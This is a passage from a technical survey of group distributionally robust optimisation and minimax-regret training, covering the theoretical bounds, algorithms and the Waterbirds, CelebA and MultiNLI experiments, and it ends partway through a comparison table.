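Their method estimates each baseline by fitting a model to the reweighted sample, then minimises the largest empirical regret. For losses between 0 and 1, they prove that with high probability the regret in every group is at most

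R* + C·√(k/n_min) + C·k/n_min,

written here for groups. R* is the smallest worst-case regret that any allowed predictor achieves, n_min is the size of the smallest group, k grows with the complexity of the model class and the number of groups, and C is a constant. More data from the large groups alone will not tighten this bound.

Agarwal and Zhang compare the guarantees on domains whose outcomes have the same mean but different variances. Minimax regret keeps each domain's risk within a small error of that domain's own variance, whereas group DRO guarantees only that each risk is at most the largest variance plus the same error. For example, two domains might each have mean 0 and 100 observations, with variances of 1 and 100. Group DRO returns the sample mean of the noisy domain, which has an expected squared error of 1. Minimax regret returns the midpoint of the two sample means, which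 has an expected squared error of about 0.25. The quiet domain's sample mean alone would have an error of 0.01, so minimax regret reduces the influence of the noise but doesn't use the cleaner data efficiently.

For squared loss and a convex class of predictors, the error terms shrink to the order of √(R*·k/n_min) + k/n_min. If k/n_min is 0.0001, the general bound adds about 0.01 to R*, ignoring constants. The improved bound adds 0.0001 when R* is zero and about 0.002 when R* is 0.04, so the gain is largest when one predictor is nearly best in every domain. Agarwal and Zhang also construct a case in which group DRO's worst risk cannot approach its optimum faster than about 1/√n. Regret fluctuates less with sample noise than raw risk does, because the same noisy examples enter both of its terms and much of the fluctuation cancels.

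A rescaled variant divides each regret by a factor that grows as the group's share p shrinks, roughly 1/√p in general and 1/p for squared loss. This is meant to give large groups a tighter guarantee than small ones. It does so if one predictor is best in every domain, and each domain's error bound then depends on how much data that domain has. If no single predictor is best in every domain, the scaling changes the solution however much data there is. In the running example, with 90% of the training data from A, the 1/√p factor moves t from 0.5 to about 0.37 and raises the worst regret from 0.25 to 0.40. The 1/p factor moves t to 0.25 and raises the worst regret to 0.56. Agarwal and Zhang write that the variant keeps the worst-case guarantees of the basic method, but that seems right only when R* is close to zero.

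### Linear regression

Mo and colleagues give an algorithm for losses that are smooth and strongly convex in the parameters θ. It first fits each domain separately and records the fitted risks as baselines. Each step then computes the domains' current regrets Q_e and gradients ∇_e, chooses mixture weights γ_e that maximise

Σ_e γ_e Q_e − (1/2L)·‖Σ_e γ_e ∇_e‖²,

and moves θ by −(1/L)·Σ_e γ_e ∇_e, where L bounds how sharply the risks curve. The first term favours domains with high regret, and the second penalises weights that would lead to a large step.

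In the running example, L is 2. At t = 0.1, the regrets are 0.01 and 0.81, and the gradients are 0.2 and −1.8. The best weights are one half each, and a single step moves t to the solution, 0.5. Convergence is slower when the curvature varies. If the largest curvature is ten times the smallest, the guaranteed upper bound on the squared distance to the solution falls by 18% per step.

Mo and colleagues also compare what the estimators converge to with unlimited data in each domain.

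| Method | Depends on training proportions | Depends on noise levels | Moves with a change common to all domains | Returns one domain's coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | Yes | No | Yes | If that domain supplies all the data |
| Group DRO | No | Yes | Yes | If that domain's unexplained variance is large enough |
| Maximin effects | No | No | No | For example, if that domain's coefficients are all zero |
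| Minimax regret | No | No | Yes | Only if all domains share the same coefficients |

When the inputs have the same covariance in every domain, the two methods that subtract a non-zero baseline can be described geometrically, with each domain's best coefficients as a point. Maximin effects returns the point in the convex hull closest to the origin. Minimax regret returns the centre of the smallest ellipsoid that encloses all the points, which in one dimension is the midpoint of the two extremes.

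For instance, if the domains have slopes of 2 and 4, maximin effects gives a slope of 2 and minimax regret gives 3. If every domain's slope falls by 3, to −1 and 1, both methods return 0, so the minimax regret estimate also falls by 3, while the maximin effects estimate falls by only 2. However, maximin effects guarantees more explained variance. With input variance 1, its slope of 2 explains at least 4 units of variance in each of the original domains, while the slope of 3 guarantees only 3. Mo and colleagues prove that this shortfall can never exceed the minimax regret, which is 1 here.

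Minimax regret prevents a single domain from dominating just because it is noisy, but a domain that differs from the rest can still pull the solution a long way. Suppose 99 centres have a slope of 1 and one has a slope of 3, perhaps because someone there recorded a variable in the wrong units. Minimax regret gives a slope of 2, with a regret of 1 at every centre. Pooled training on equal amounts of data from each centre gives a slope of 1.02 and an average regret of 0.04.

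### Treatment effects from several sites

Zhang and colleagues compare raw risk, improvement over a reference, and regret for predicting a treatment's effect on people at a new site from their characteristics. The data come from several sites that have each tested the treatment. A person's effect is the difference between their outcomes with and without treatment, and nobody can observe both. So each site's data show the average effect for people with given characteristics, but generally not how widely individual effects vary around it.

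Raw risk includes that variation, so even unlimited data is in general not enough to estimate it. Under squared loss, regret excludes the variation and equals the average squared distance between the predicted effect and the site's average effect, which can be estimated. The argument for regret is therefore stronger here than in ordinary prediction, where group DRO is at least computable.

The method requires data on the characteristics of people at the new site, and it assumes that the effect there is a weighted average of the effects at the training sites. The solution is then also a weighted average. If τ_s is the effect function at site s, the weights q_s maximise

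Σ_s q_s E[τ_s²] − E[(Σ_s q_s τ_s)²],

which measures how far the sites' effects spread around their blend. With effects of 0 and 1 at two sites, this is q − q², and the best weight is one half. Sites with positive weight all have the same regret, the largest one. Each site need only share its fitted effect function, so patient records can stay where they are.

Zhang and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with ten sites and 5,000 observations in total. They compared minimax regret with pooled training and the zero reference, but left out raw risk because it has no general solution that can be identified from the data. Minimax regret had the lowest worst-site error, and uneven site sizes hardly affected it. The pooled model's error depended heavily on which sites were large. The zero reference was stable but too conservative, with the highest worst-site errors of the three. This ranking was expected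 because the measure was worst-case regret, so the more useful finding is that minimax regret was stable under uneven site sizes. Some sites with intermediate effects had higher errors under minimax regret than under the alternatives.

### Unobserved populations and the transplant data

Like Eastwood and colleagues, Mo and colleagues treat the m training domains as random draws from a larger population of domains. Their target, however, is the largest regret over every domain the population could produce. They prove that with high probability this regret exceeds the lowest achievable value by no more than a constant times

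√((k + log m)/n_min) + (k·log(m/k)/m)^(1/a).

The first term shrinks with more examples per domain, and the second shrinks only with more domains. The exponent a describes how rare near-worst domains are. The chance of drawing a domain whose regret is within a small δ of the maximum is roughly proportional to δ^a. If the domains' slopes are uniform between 0 and 1, a is 1, and doubling the number of domains roughly halves the second term. If five coefficients vary freely, a is about 5 under the condition Mo and colleagues state for linear regression, and halving the term takes about 32 times as many domains. The guarantee still holds with many inputs and a few dozen hospitals, but it is likely to be weak.

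In their simulations, increasing the number of training groups from 25 to 400 improved minimax regret on unseen groups. They also scored the four methods by raw risk, unexplained variance and average risk. Each method was close to the best on the measure it optimises, so such experiments cannot show which measure to use.

The transplant study from the previous section also tests minimax regret on real records. The inputs were about a dozen facts about patient and donor, such as age, time on dialysis and how long the kidney had been kept cold. Mo and colleagues held out 100 patients per centre for testing and averaged the results over 30 random splits. Besides adding noise at one centre, they changed the effects of the inputs there by adding up to 0.4 times the sum of the inputs to the outcome. The worst regrets of pooled training and maximin effects then rose considerably, while minimax regret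 did as well as any other method or better. Both changes were artificial. Since pooled training was slightly ahead on the unaltered records, the study offers no evidence that these hospitals needed any of the robust methods.

### Between average risk and worst regret

Osama and colleagues choose how far the weights can move by asking how uncertain the training proportions are. With m domains and n examples, they allow every set of weights whose Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) from the observed proportions is at most

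(m·log₂(n + 1) − log₂(1 − β))/n.

This set contains the true proportions with probability at least β. They then minimise the worst weighted average of the domain regrets over the set. The method becomes minimax regret as β approaches 1, and ERM as n grows with β fixed. In the running example, suppose 10% of the observations come from B and β is 99%. With 100 observations, B's weight can rise to about 0.32, and t is also 0.32. With 10,000 observations, both are about 0.12.

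The method was tested on a shop that must decide how much to stock under ten different conditions. There were 400 observations, about 70% of them from one condition. Averaged over repeated draws, the method's worst excess cost was around 60, compared with 80 for minimising the largest raw risk and 105 for ERM. When the conditions kept their training frequencies, the excess costs were 28, 25 and 23, in the same order. The method protects against misjudging the proportions from a small sample, but not against proportions that change later, which is the usual worry in domain generalisation.

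One can also minimise the average risk while limiting the regret in each domain. Agarwal and Zhang interpret invariant risk minimisation (IRM) as minimising the pooled risk subject to a regret of at most ε in every training domain. With 90% of the data from A, the running example has no solution for ε below 0.25. The solution is t = 0.5 at ε = 0.25, t = 0.3 at ε = 0.49, and the ERM answer when ε is at least 0.81.

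This reading loses the feature of IRM that matters for unseen domains. On Colored MNIST, IRM is designed to reject colour because the best use of colour differs between the domains. But with error rate as the loss, following colour is the best available strategy in both training domains, so its regret is zero in both. It therefore satisfies the constraint for every ε, and it also has the lowest pooled risk. Minimax regret over the two training domains selects colour for the same reason, and group DRO selects it too. Subtracting a baseline corrects for unequal noise, but the result still depends on which groups are listed.

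### Errors in the baseline

The lowest achievable risk is unknown, and an error in estimating it shifts the solution. Let d = 1 in the running example, so that B's lowest achievable risk is 1. An estimate of 0.5 gives t = 0.75 and raises the regret in A from 0.25 to 0.56. An estimate of 1.5 gives t = 0.25 and a regret of 0.56 in B. Without a baseline, t and the regret in A would both be 1, so even a baseline that removes half of the noise is an improvement.

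Small domains are the most likely source of such errors. If a linear model with p coefficients is fitted to n examples with noise variance σ², its expected risk on those examples is σ²(1 − p/n). With about twelve coefficients, the fitted baseline would be about 11% too low at the smallest transplant centre, which has 110 patients left for training, and 1% too low at the largest. A baseline that is too low makes a domain's regret look too high, so the small domain gains more influence than the data justify.

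Suppose every domain has the same true coefficients and all but one have plenty of data. The small domain has 30 examples, ten input variables and noise variance 1. The true coefficients have zero regret there, but their estimated regret averages one third, because the domain's baseline comes from a model that partly fits the noise in those 30 examples. Minimising the worst estimated regret then moves the solution about halfway from the true coefficients to the overfitted ones. A model flexible enough to memorise the small domain would have a baseline of zero there, so the domain's noise would count in full, as it does when no baseline is subtracted.

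Measuring the baseline on held-out data removes this bias but introduces the opposite one. A model trained on 80 examples does worse on new data than the best model of its class, so the estimated baseline is too high and the domain loses influence. Adding data from other domains when fitting the small domain's model, as Słowik and Bottou advise, should reduce both errors. With hundreds of small domains, it may be safer to use a single reference predictor trained on all the data, and accept that the final model will be pulled towards it.

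### Groups defined by their labels

Subtracting a baseline changes nothing when groups are defined partly by the label. Each Waterbirds group contains a single label, so a model trained on that group alone can always predict that label and reach zero risk. All four baselines are therefore zero, and minimax regret is identical to group DRO, no matter how many images are blurred or mislabelled. A useful baseline would have to come from a reference model that is not given the group, or from a judgement about acceptable error.

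### Dependence on the other predictors

Regret also depends on which predictors the learner could have chosen. In the three-predictor example of Agarwal and Zhang from the previous section, minimax regret preferred f₂, with risks of 0.5 and 0.9, to the more balanced f₃, with risks of 0.51 and 0.4. This happened partly because the learner had to pick exactly one predictor. A learner that could choose at random would use f₁ about 46% of the time and f₃ otherwise, for an expected regret of 0.28 in each domain. It would never use f₂, because at every weighting of the two domains either f₁ or f₃ has a lower average risk. The solver that Agarwal and Zhang propose fits predictors to such weighted averages, so it would not select f₂ either.

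Randomising does not fully remove the objection, because the randomised predictor has an expected risk of 0.68 in the second domain, while the risk of f₃ never exceeds 0.51. If the user instead rules out f₁, which is useless in the second domain, before computing the baselines, the lowest risk in the first domain rises from 0 to 0.5, the largest regret of f₃ falls from 0.51 to 0.01, and minimax regret selects f₃. Removing a predictor that nobody would deploy therefore reverses the choice between the other two, which cannot happen when the objective is raw risk.

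## Training algorithms and their cost

To train a model for the worst group, one can simulate the game between a learner and an adversary:

minimise over θ the maximum over q of Σ_g q_g R_g(θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and q for the group weights. Most algorithms do not put all the weight on the worst group at once. They move θ a little to lower the weighted risk, move q a little to raise it, and repeat.

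### The online algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues designed an algorithm that needs only one training example at a time. Each step has four parts:

1. Pick a group g uniformly at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where ℓ is the model's loss on the example and η_q is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Move θ by −η_θ q_g ∇ℓ, an ordinary gradient step scaled by the group's new weight.

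The weight update is easier to follow in a full-batch version, which uses every group's average loss at once. Suppose two groups have weights (0.5, 0.5) and losses 1.0 and 0.4, and η_q is 1. Multiplying the weights by e^1.0 and e^0.4 gives 1.359 and 0.746. Dividing these by their sum, 2.105, gives new weights of about (0.65, 0.35).

If the losses stayed the same, the first group's weight would rise to 0.77 after a second update and 0.86 after a third. In practice, the extra weight lowers the first group's loss, which slows the shift. Only the difference between the losses matters, so losses of 1.6 and 1.0 would give the same weights.

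In the one-example version, a group gains weight whenever the algorithm samples it, because losses are not negative. Sampling would raise the first group's weight from 0.5 to 0.73, or the second's from 0.5 to 0.60. Over many steps, the group with the higher loss gains more.

For neural networks, Sagawa and colleagues use small batches and add momentum to the parameter step. Computing the loss and its gradient takes most of the time, so a pass through the data takes less than 5% longer than in standard training.

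### Always training on the worst group

A simpler method takes each gradient step only on the group with the highest current loss. In the running example with d = 0 and η_θ = 0.1, a step on A changes t to 0.8t and a step on B changes it to 0.8t + 0.2. Starting from t = 0.1, the method soon alternates between about 0.44 and 0.56, because each step overshoots the solution at 0.5 and gives the other domain the higher risk. The largest risk stays at 0.31, compared with 0.25 at the solution. Smaller steps would narrow the cycle but slow training.

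When the weights change gradually and both step sizes are 0.1, t settles at 0.5. The two losses are equal there, so the weights stop changing, and the weighted gradients cancel. Gradual updates also help when the losses come from small batches, because one unrepresentative batch cannot shift all the training to a different group. Sagawa and colleagues observed instability in an earlier algorithm by Yonatan Oren and colleagues that picked the worst group at each step.

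Another possibility is the threshold form of the capped objective, which contains the term max(0, R_g − β). This form is hard to use with single examples because replacing the risk R_g with the loss on one example generally gives biased estimates of the term and its gradient. For example, suppose a group's loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability and β = 0.5. The group's risk is 0.5, so the term is zero, but the single-example estimate is 0 or 0.5, which averages 0.25.

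### The convergence guarantee

Sagawa and colleagues prove that after T steps the expected error is at most

2m · √(10(B_Θ² B_∇² + B_ℓ² log m)/T).

The error is the largest group risk of the trained model minus the lowest achievable value. B_Θ bounds the length of the parameter vector, B_∇ the length of the loss gradient, and B_ℓ the loss. The loss must be convex in the parameters, and the bound applies to the average of θ over all steps, not to its final value.

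The running example with absolute error shows why the average matters. The risks are t in A and 1 − t in B. While t is below 0.5, B's weight grows and pushes t upwards. When t reaches 0.5, B's weight is still above one half, so t keeps rising until A has enough weight to push it back down. The parameter and the weights can circle the solution indefinitely, but their averages approach it. The average parameter is useful because the risks are convex, so no group's risk at that parameter exceeds its average risk over the iterations.

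The bound is loose when there are many groups. With B_Θ B_∇ = B_ℓ = 1, it guarantees an error of 0.1 only after about 150,000 steps for 4 groups and 85 million for 64. These are upper limits, and training may need far fewer steps. The proof also assumes that every step uses a new example drawn from the group's distribution. When the algorithm reuses a fixed training set, the bound applies to the largest training loss among the groups and doesn't account for the gap between training and test loss. On Waterbirds, the algorithm as written would draw each of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land about 21 times in 4,795 steps.

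### How many examples the worst case requires

The factor m in the bound comes from sampling one group at a time. The proof multiplies the sampled group's loss by m and counts the others as zero, which keeps the estimates of the group losses unbiased but gives them high variance. Drawing one example from every group in each round avoids this. Reaching an error of ε then takes on the order of (log m)/ε² rounds, or (m log m)/ε² examples, instead of (m² log m)/ε² examples.

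Lijun Zhang and colleagues (2023) established this rate for group DRO with stochastic mirror descent, the general method behind the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization over Decentralized Networks*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe the rate as the best known and cite a lower bound of order m/ε², so it can be improved by at most a factor of log m.

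Fitting a separate convex model to each of m groups, to within error ε, takes on the order of 1/ε² examples per group, or m/ε² in all. Training one shared model for the worst case takes about the same total, if we treat the difficulty of the model class as a constant.

That constant can be large, in which case sharing greatly reduces the number of examples needed. Nika Haghtalab, Michael Jordan and Eric Zhao (2022) analysed on-demand sampling, in which the learner decides during training which group to draw from next. With K predictors to choose from, learning m groups separately takes on the order of m log K/ε² examples, while on-demand sampling takes (log K + m log m)/ε². The log K term covers learning from the current mixture, and the m log m term covers finding out which groups are doing badly. With 10 groups and log K = 1,000, the totals are 10,000/ε² and about 1,020/ε², ignoring constants.

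Separate models approach the lowest risk in each group, while a shared model approaches only the lowest worst-case risk. On-demand sampling also requires a source of new examples. A hospital network may be able to label more images from a hospital where the model performs poorly, but someone with a fixed dataset cannot collect more.

### Fixed datasets and excess risk

For fixed datasets, *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that reduces the noise in the gradients. It occasionally computes the exact gradient over all the data at a reference point. Between these computations, it draws one example from each group to estimate how the gradient has changed since the reference point. When the model has changed little, this difference is small and the estimate has little noise. If the loss is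 smooth and each group's average loss is convex, the computation required is of order m√(n̄ log m)/ε, where n̄ is the average group size.

This takes fewer gradient computations than stochastic mirror descent when ε is below about √(log m/n̄). With 10 groups of 10,000 examples, that threshold is about 0.015. At ε = 0.001, this method needs about 1.5 million gradient computations and stochastic mirror descent about 23 million, again ignoring constants. But a risk estimated from 10,000 examples with losses between 0 and 1 is uncertain by up to about 0.005. The extra precision from the faster method therefore mostly doesn't carry over to new examples, though it may matter to someone who needs the exact solution on the training set.

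Minimax regret also requires each group's lowest risk. Yu and colleagues first run their algorithm on each group alone to estimate this minimum, then subtract the estimates from the groups' risks and run it on all the groups together. If every estimate is within δ of the group's minimum on the training data, the final error grows by at most δ. The estimates therefore need only about the same precision as the final solution, and the total computation is close to that of group DRO. The earlier solver of Agarwal and Zhang refits the model to the whole reweighted dataset after every weight update, which requires computation on the order of m·n̄·log(m·n̄)/ε² even if each refit takes only one pass through the data.

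Subtracting the baselines can change which group gains weight. In the worked example, suppose the lowest achievable losses are 0.7 in the first group and 0 in the second. The regrets are then 0.3 and 0.4, and the new weights are about (0.48, 0.52), so the second group gains weight even though its loss is less than half that of the first.

### A faster method for linear regression

Gradient methods can be slow for least squares when some combinations of inputs vary much less than others. Interior-point methods avoid this problem by solving a sequence of linear systems, but the known bound on the number of systems grows with √m, where m is the number of groups. Manoj and Patel point out that copying every group k times multiplies this bound by √k but leaves the objective unchanged.

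They use block Lewis weights, which measure the importance of each group's block of data, to relate the worst-group problem to a suitable weighted least-squares problem. Their algorithm finds a solution whose largest root-mean-square error is within a factor 1 + ε of the optimum. The number of linear systems is of order

min(r, m)^(1/3) / ε^(2/3),

apart from logarithmic factors, where r is the number of linearly independent inputs. With 10,000 groups, 20 inputs and ε = 0.1, this expression is about 13, while √m is 100.

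However, the comparison is of little use for predicting running time, because the full bound includes a logarithm raised to the power 14/3. Taken literally, that factor would be several hundred thousand for a million examples. The advance is that the bound stops growing with the number of groups, apart from logarithms, once there are more groups than inputs. Interior-point methods also remain better at high precision, because the computation they need grows only with log(1/ε).

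### Groups that cannot pool their data

Hospitals or devices may be unable to send their data to a central computer. Bai and colleagues treat each connected worker as a group with its own data and its own copy of the model. The weight update needs every worker's risk under the same model, but a worker cannot evaluate another worker's model without receiving it. Instead, each worker reports the loss of its own copy on its own data. The resulting error is at most proportional to the distance between the copies, and repeated averaging with neighbours keeps that distance small.

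Bai and colleagues then bound the error of each worker's model by its disagreement with the other copies plus two cumulative regrets. One regret compares the weights used during training with the best fixed weights in hindsight, and the other does the same for the model parameters. For convex risks, the error falls as √(log m/T) if the workers communicate often enough. This guarantee applies to the time-average of each worker's own model. Earlier decentralised methods had guarantees only for a global average that no worker holds, and they solved a modified problem with a penalty on the weights.

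In theory, each update requires on the order of log m/√ρ communication rounds, where ρ measures how quickly information spreads through the network. On a ring of m nodes, ρ shrinks as 1/m², so the number of rounds required grows roughly as m log m. In experiments on a ring, training was stable with one or three rounds per update, which suggests that the theoretical requirement is stricter than necessary.

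Differentially private training can conflict with group DRO. It limits how much any one example can affect the model by shortening (clipping) long gradients and then adding noise, while group DRO relies on large contributions from the worst group. If the clipping limit is 1 and an example has a gradient of length 0.8 and a weight of 5, clipping shortens the weighted gradient from 4 to 1, which reduces the example's effective weight from 5 to 1.25.

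*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) samples each batch according to the group weights, so a group with weight 0.4 supplies 40% of the examples. Sampling a group more heavily reduces its members' privacy, so the method lowers that group's clipping limit to keep the privacy loss per step constant.

Including all the groups in every batch also makes training steadier. At t = 0.5 in the running example, the gradient is 1 in A and −1 in B, so the correct average is zero. A method that picks one group per step gets 1 or −1, no matter how large the batch is. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the new method's worst-group accuracy was 64.4%, compared with 34.0% for the next best private method. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues prove convergence for convex losses, but their proof does not cover clipping, which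 distorts the weighting. Their privacy definition protects a person's features and label but not their group membership.

### Tuning the weighting rule

Users must also decide how far the group weights q can move from equal weights. One common rule subtracts a penalty of η/2 times the squared distance between the two. For two groups with losses of 1.0 and 0.4, this gives the first group a weight of 0.5 + 0.3/η, up to a maximum of 1. That weight is 0.6 at η = 3, 0.8 at η = 1, and 1 once η is 0.6 or less. The usual way to choose η is to train a model at each of several values and compare their worst-group losses on validation data. Trying every combination of five values for each of six settings would take 15,625 training runs.

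*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) adjusts such settings during a single run. An inner problem fits the model's last layer to the training data under the current penalty. An outer problem adjusts the penalty and the earlier layers to lower the largest group loss on the validation data. In a version with extra settings for shifts within groups, the learned settings gave about the same worst-group accuracy as a grid search, with differences well within the variation between runs, so the advantage is mainly reduced computation. The validation data also help train the earlier layers, so users need separate data for an unbiased estimate of performance.

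The solver requires the inner problem to be convex in the model parameters and concave in the weights, so the inner problem trains only a linear layer. Shen and colleagues note that no algorithm yet exists for the more general problem they want to solve.

### Which guarantees fail for neural networks

All the bounds above on the worst-case error assume convexity, so none of them covers training a whole neural network. Averaging the parameters is also no longer justified, because the average of two good networks can be a bad one. In their main comparison, Sagawa and colleagues evaluate the model from the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy. A model chosen this way would not have a guarantee even in the convex case.

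Theoretical guarantees for non-convex problems are much weaker. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (Khan and Xu, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds an approximate stationary point of the game, where neither player can gain at more than a small rate by making a small change. Such a point can be far from the solution. Suppose a tiny network predicts t = ab in the running example, with parameters a and b. At a = b = 0, the gradients for both parameters are zero, and B has the higher risk, so the adversary does best by putting all the weight on B. This is an exact stationary point with a largest risk of 1, although ab = 0.5 would reduce that risk to 0.25. Random starting values would normally avoid this point, but an algorithm that returned it would still satisfy the guarantee.

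Training also takes more computation. Group weights enter the objective linearly, and under the corresponding condition Khan and Xu need on the order of 1/ε⁶ fresh examples, or √N/ε⁴ gradient computations on a fixed set of N examples. These rates are not directly comparable with the convex ones because ε here measures how close the gradients are to zero. The results also assume a smooth loss or a particular non-smooth structure, which many networks lack.

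With bounded losses and suitable step sizes, the exponential update still guarantees that the weighted loss, averaged over the whole run, stays close to the worst group's average loss, however the model changes. If each model update also found the global minimum of the current weighted loss, a model picked at random from the run would have an expected risk in every group no higher than the best worst-case value plus a small error. Randomising helps here in the same way as the coin toss between two specialists. But gradient training provides no proof that it has found a global minimum, so for networks the result remains conditional.

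The problem becomes convex again if one freezes the earlier layers and trains only a linear last layer, as Bai and colleagues do in their image experiment. The guarantee then holds only relative to other models that use the same features, so it cannot help a group if the frozen layers have discarded the features that distinguish it.

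## Networks that fit every training group

A large neural network can often classify every training example correctly, including those in the smallest group. ERM and group DRO then both reach an objective close to zero, so neither changes the model much further. Accuracy on new examples may still differ greatly between groups, because a network can fit one group by learning a general pattern and another by memorising its members.

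### Why the two objectives coincide

If losses are non-negative and the smallest group makes up a share p of the training data, the average training loss is at least p times the loss of any group. An average loss of ε therefore limits the largest group loss to ε/p. In Waterbirds, where the smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 training images, an average loss of 0.0001 keeps every group's loss below about 0.009. Training with ERM to this point therefore also nearly minimises the group DRO objective.

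The risk of a model f on new examples from group g is

R_g(f) = R̂_g(f) + δ_g(f),

where R̂_g is the average training loss in the group and δ_g is the generalisation gap. Once the training losses are zero, the gap is the whole of the risk. Many different settings of a large network's parameters give zero training loss, and both objectives rate them all as equally good, however much their gaps differ. (A noisy group then no longer dominates the objective either.)

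The gap tends to be largest in rare groups. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) shows why with a simulated classification task. One input matches the label in 90% of the training examples, a second identifies it almost perfectly, and another 1,200 inputs are pure noise. The inputs are scaled so that the first is easier to learn than the second. ERM used the first input to classify the majority and the noise to memorise the exceptions. The noise is different in new data, so the model misclassified the exceptions there, although it could have fitted the training set using the second input alone.

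### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Sagawa and colleagues tested the argument on three datasets, starting from a pretrained image classifier (ResNet-50) or language model (BERT). In Waterbirds, the smallest group is waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and each group is a combination of hair colour and gender. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men and 22,880 show blond women.

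MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nobody" are much more common in contradictions, so a model can learn to treat them as a sign of contradiction. Dividing the pairs by label and by whether the second sentence contains such a word gives six groups. The smallest, in which the second sentence follows from the first and contains a negation, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

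They trained each network in up to three ways. The first, standard training, continued until the network fitted the data almost perfectly. The second used a strong ℓ2 penalty, which is proportional to the squared length of the parameter vector and discourages a close fit. They raised its coefficient from 0.0001 in standard image training to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The third was early stopping, after a single pass through the data for the image networks.

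| Training | Dataset | ERM, worst group in training | Group DRO, worst group in training | ERM, worst group in test | Group DRO, worst group in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9 | 100.0 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 99.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 97.5 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 40.4 | 93.4 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
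| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 74.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 85.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 83.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

(All figures are accuracies in per cent.)

Under standard training, the two methods had the same worst-group test accuracy on CelebA and nearly the same on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues describe the methods as performing similarly, but group DRO was 17 points better on Waterbirds. This gap is consistent with the zero-loss argument, which implies only that neither objective distinguishes between two models that both fit the training data. Weighting the groups differently during training can still produce different models, as apparently happened on Waterbirds.

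With a strong penalty or early stopping, the network cannot fit every training example, so the objectives lead to different errors. ERM fits the rare group poorly because errors there hardly affect the average loss. Group DRO keeps the worst group's training accuracy high, and most of that accuracy carries over to new examples. With early stopping, its average test accuracy was about 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than ERM's.

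Comparing the methods only within each row of the table overstates the advantage of group DRO, because regularisation made ERM much worse on both image datasets. Group DRO's best result in the table beats ERM's best by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI. A stronger penalty did not help BERT on MultiNLI, so the gain there came from early stopping.

### Adjusting for the size of the group

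Even with a strong penalty, the generalisation gap varies between groups. In the group DRO model for Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues add an estimate of the gap to each group's training loss:

minimise over f: max_g [R̂_g(f) + C/√n_g],

where n_g is the size of the group and C is a constant chosen on validation data. The square root comes from standard bounds on generalisation error, which shrink at this rate as a sample grows. The added term has the same form as the baselines discussed earlier, with b_g = −C/√n_g, but it raises a group's priority for being small instead of lowering it for being noisy.

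C = 2 performed best on the Waterbirds validation set. The term is then 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. When both groups have the maximum adjusted loss, the smaller group's training loss is 0.23 lower. The adjustment also separates models that ordinary group DRO treats as tied. If the smallest group has zero loss, the adjusted objective is at its minimum of 0.27, and the landbirds on land can have any loss up to 0.23 without raising it.

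Worst-group test accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. CelebA's smallest group has 1,387 images, so at the same C the difference between the largest and smallest terms is about a fifth of that in Waterbirds. When C was set too high on Waterbirds, at C = 4, small groups such as waterbirds on land gained accuracy at the expense of larger ones.

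ERM cannot use this adjustment, because constants do not change which model minimises an average.

### Group DRO against fixed weights

A simpler method than group DRO fixes each group's weight at the inverse of its size. Sagawa and colleagues compared this upweighting with the other methods. They chose each method's penalty and stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy, and for group DRO they also tuned the size adjustment.

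| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On the two image datasets, upweighting provides most of the benefit of group DRO. Assuming the reported standard deviations are independent, it falls short of group DRO by about two standard errors on Waterbirds and one and a half on CelebA, so neither difference is conclusive. On MultiNLI, it falls short by about six standard errors and does slightly worse than ERM.

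The MultiNLI failure plausibly arose because sampling the six groups equally draws each of the 1,521 pairs in the rarest group about 23 times per pass, but an average pair from the largest group only about once in two passes. Sagawa and colleagues report "extremely low training accuracy" for the rare group, with worse results on the others. They presumably mean very low training error, since drawing the rare group's examples so often should make them easier to fit. Group DRO would lower that group's weight once its loss fell below the others', whereas equal sampling keeps the weight high.

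### Balancing the data instead

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues asked whether the dynamic weights are needed. They compared group DRO with reweighting, which draws equally from every group, and with subsampling, which discards examples at random until every group is the size of the smallest. They used the three datasets above and CivilComments, a collection of toxic and non-toxic online comments. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times, and chose the one with the highest worst-group validation accuracy.

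| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
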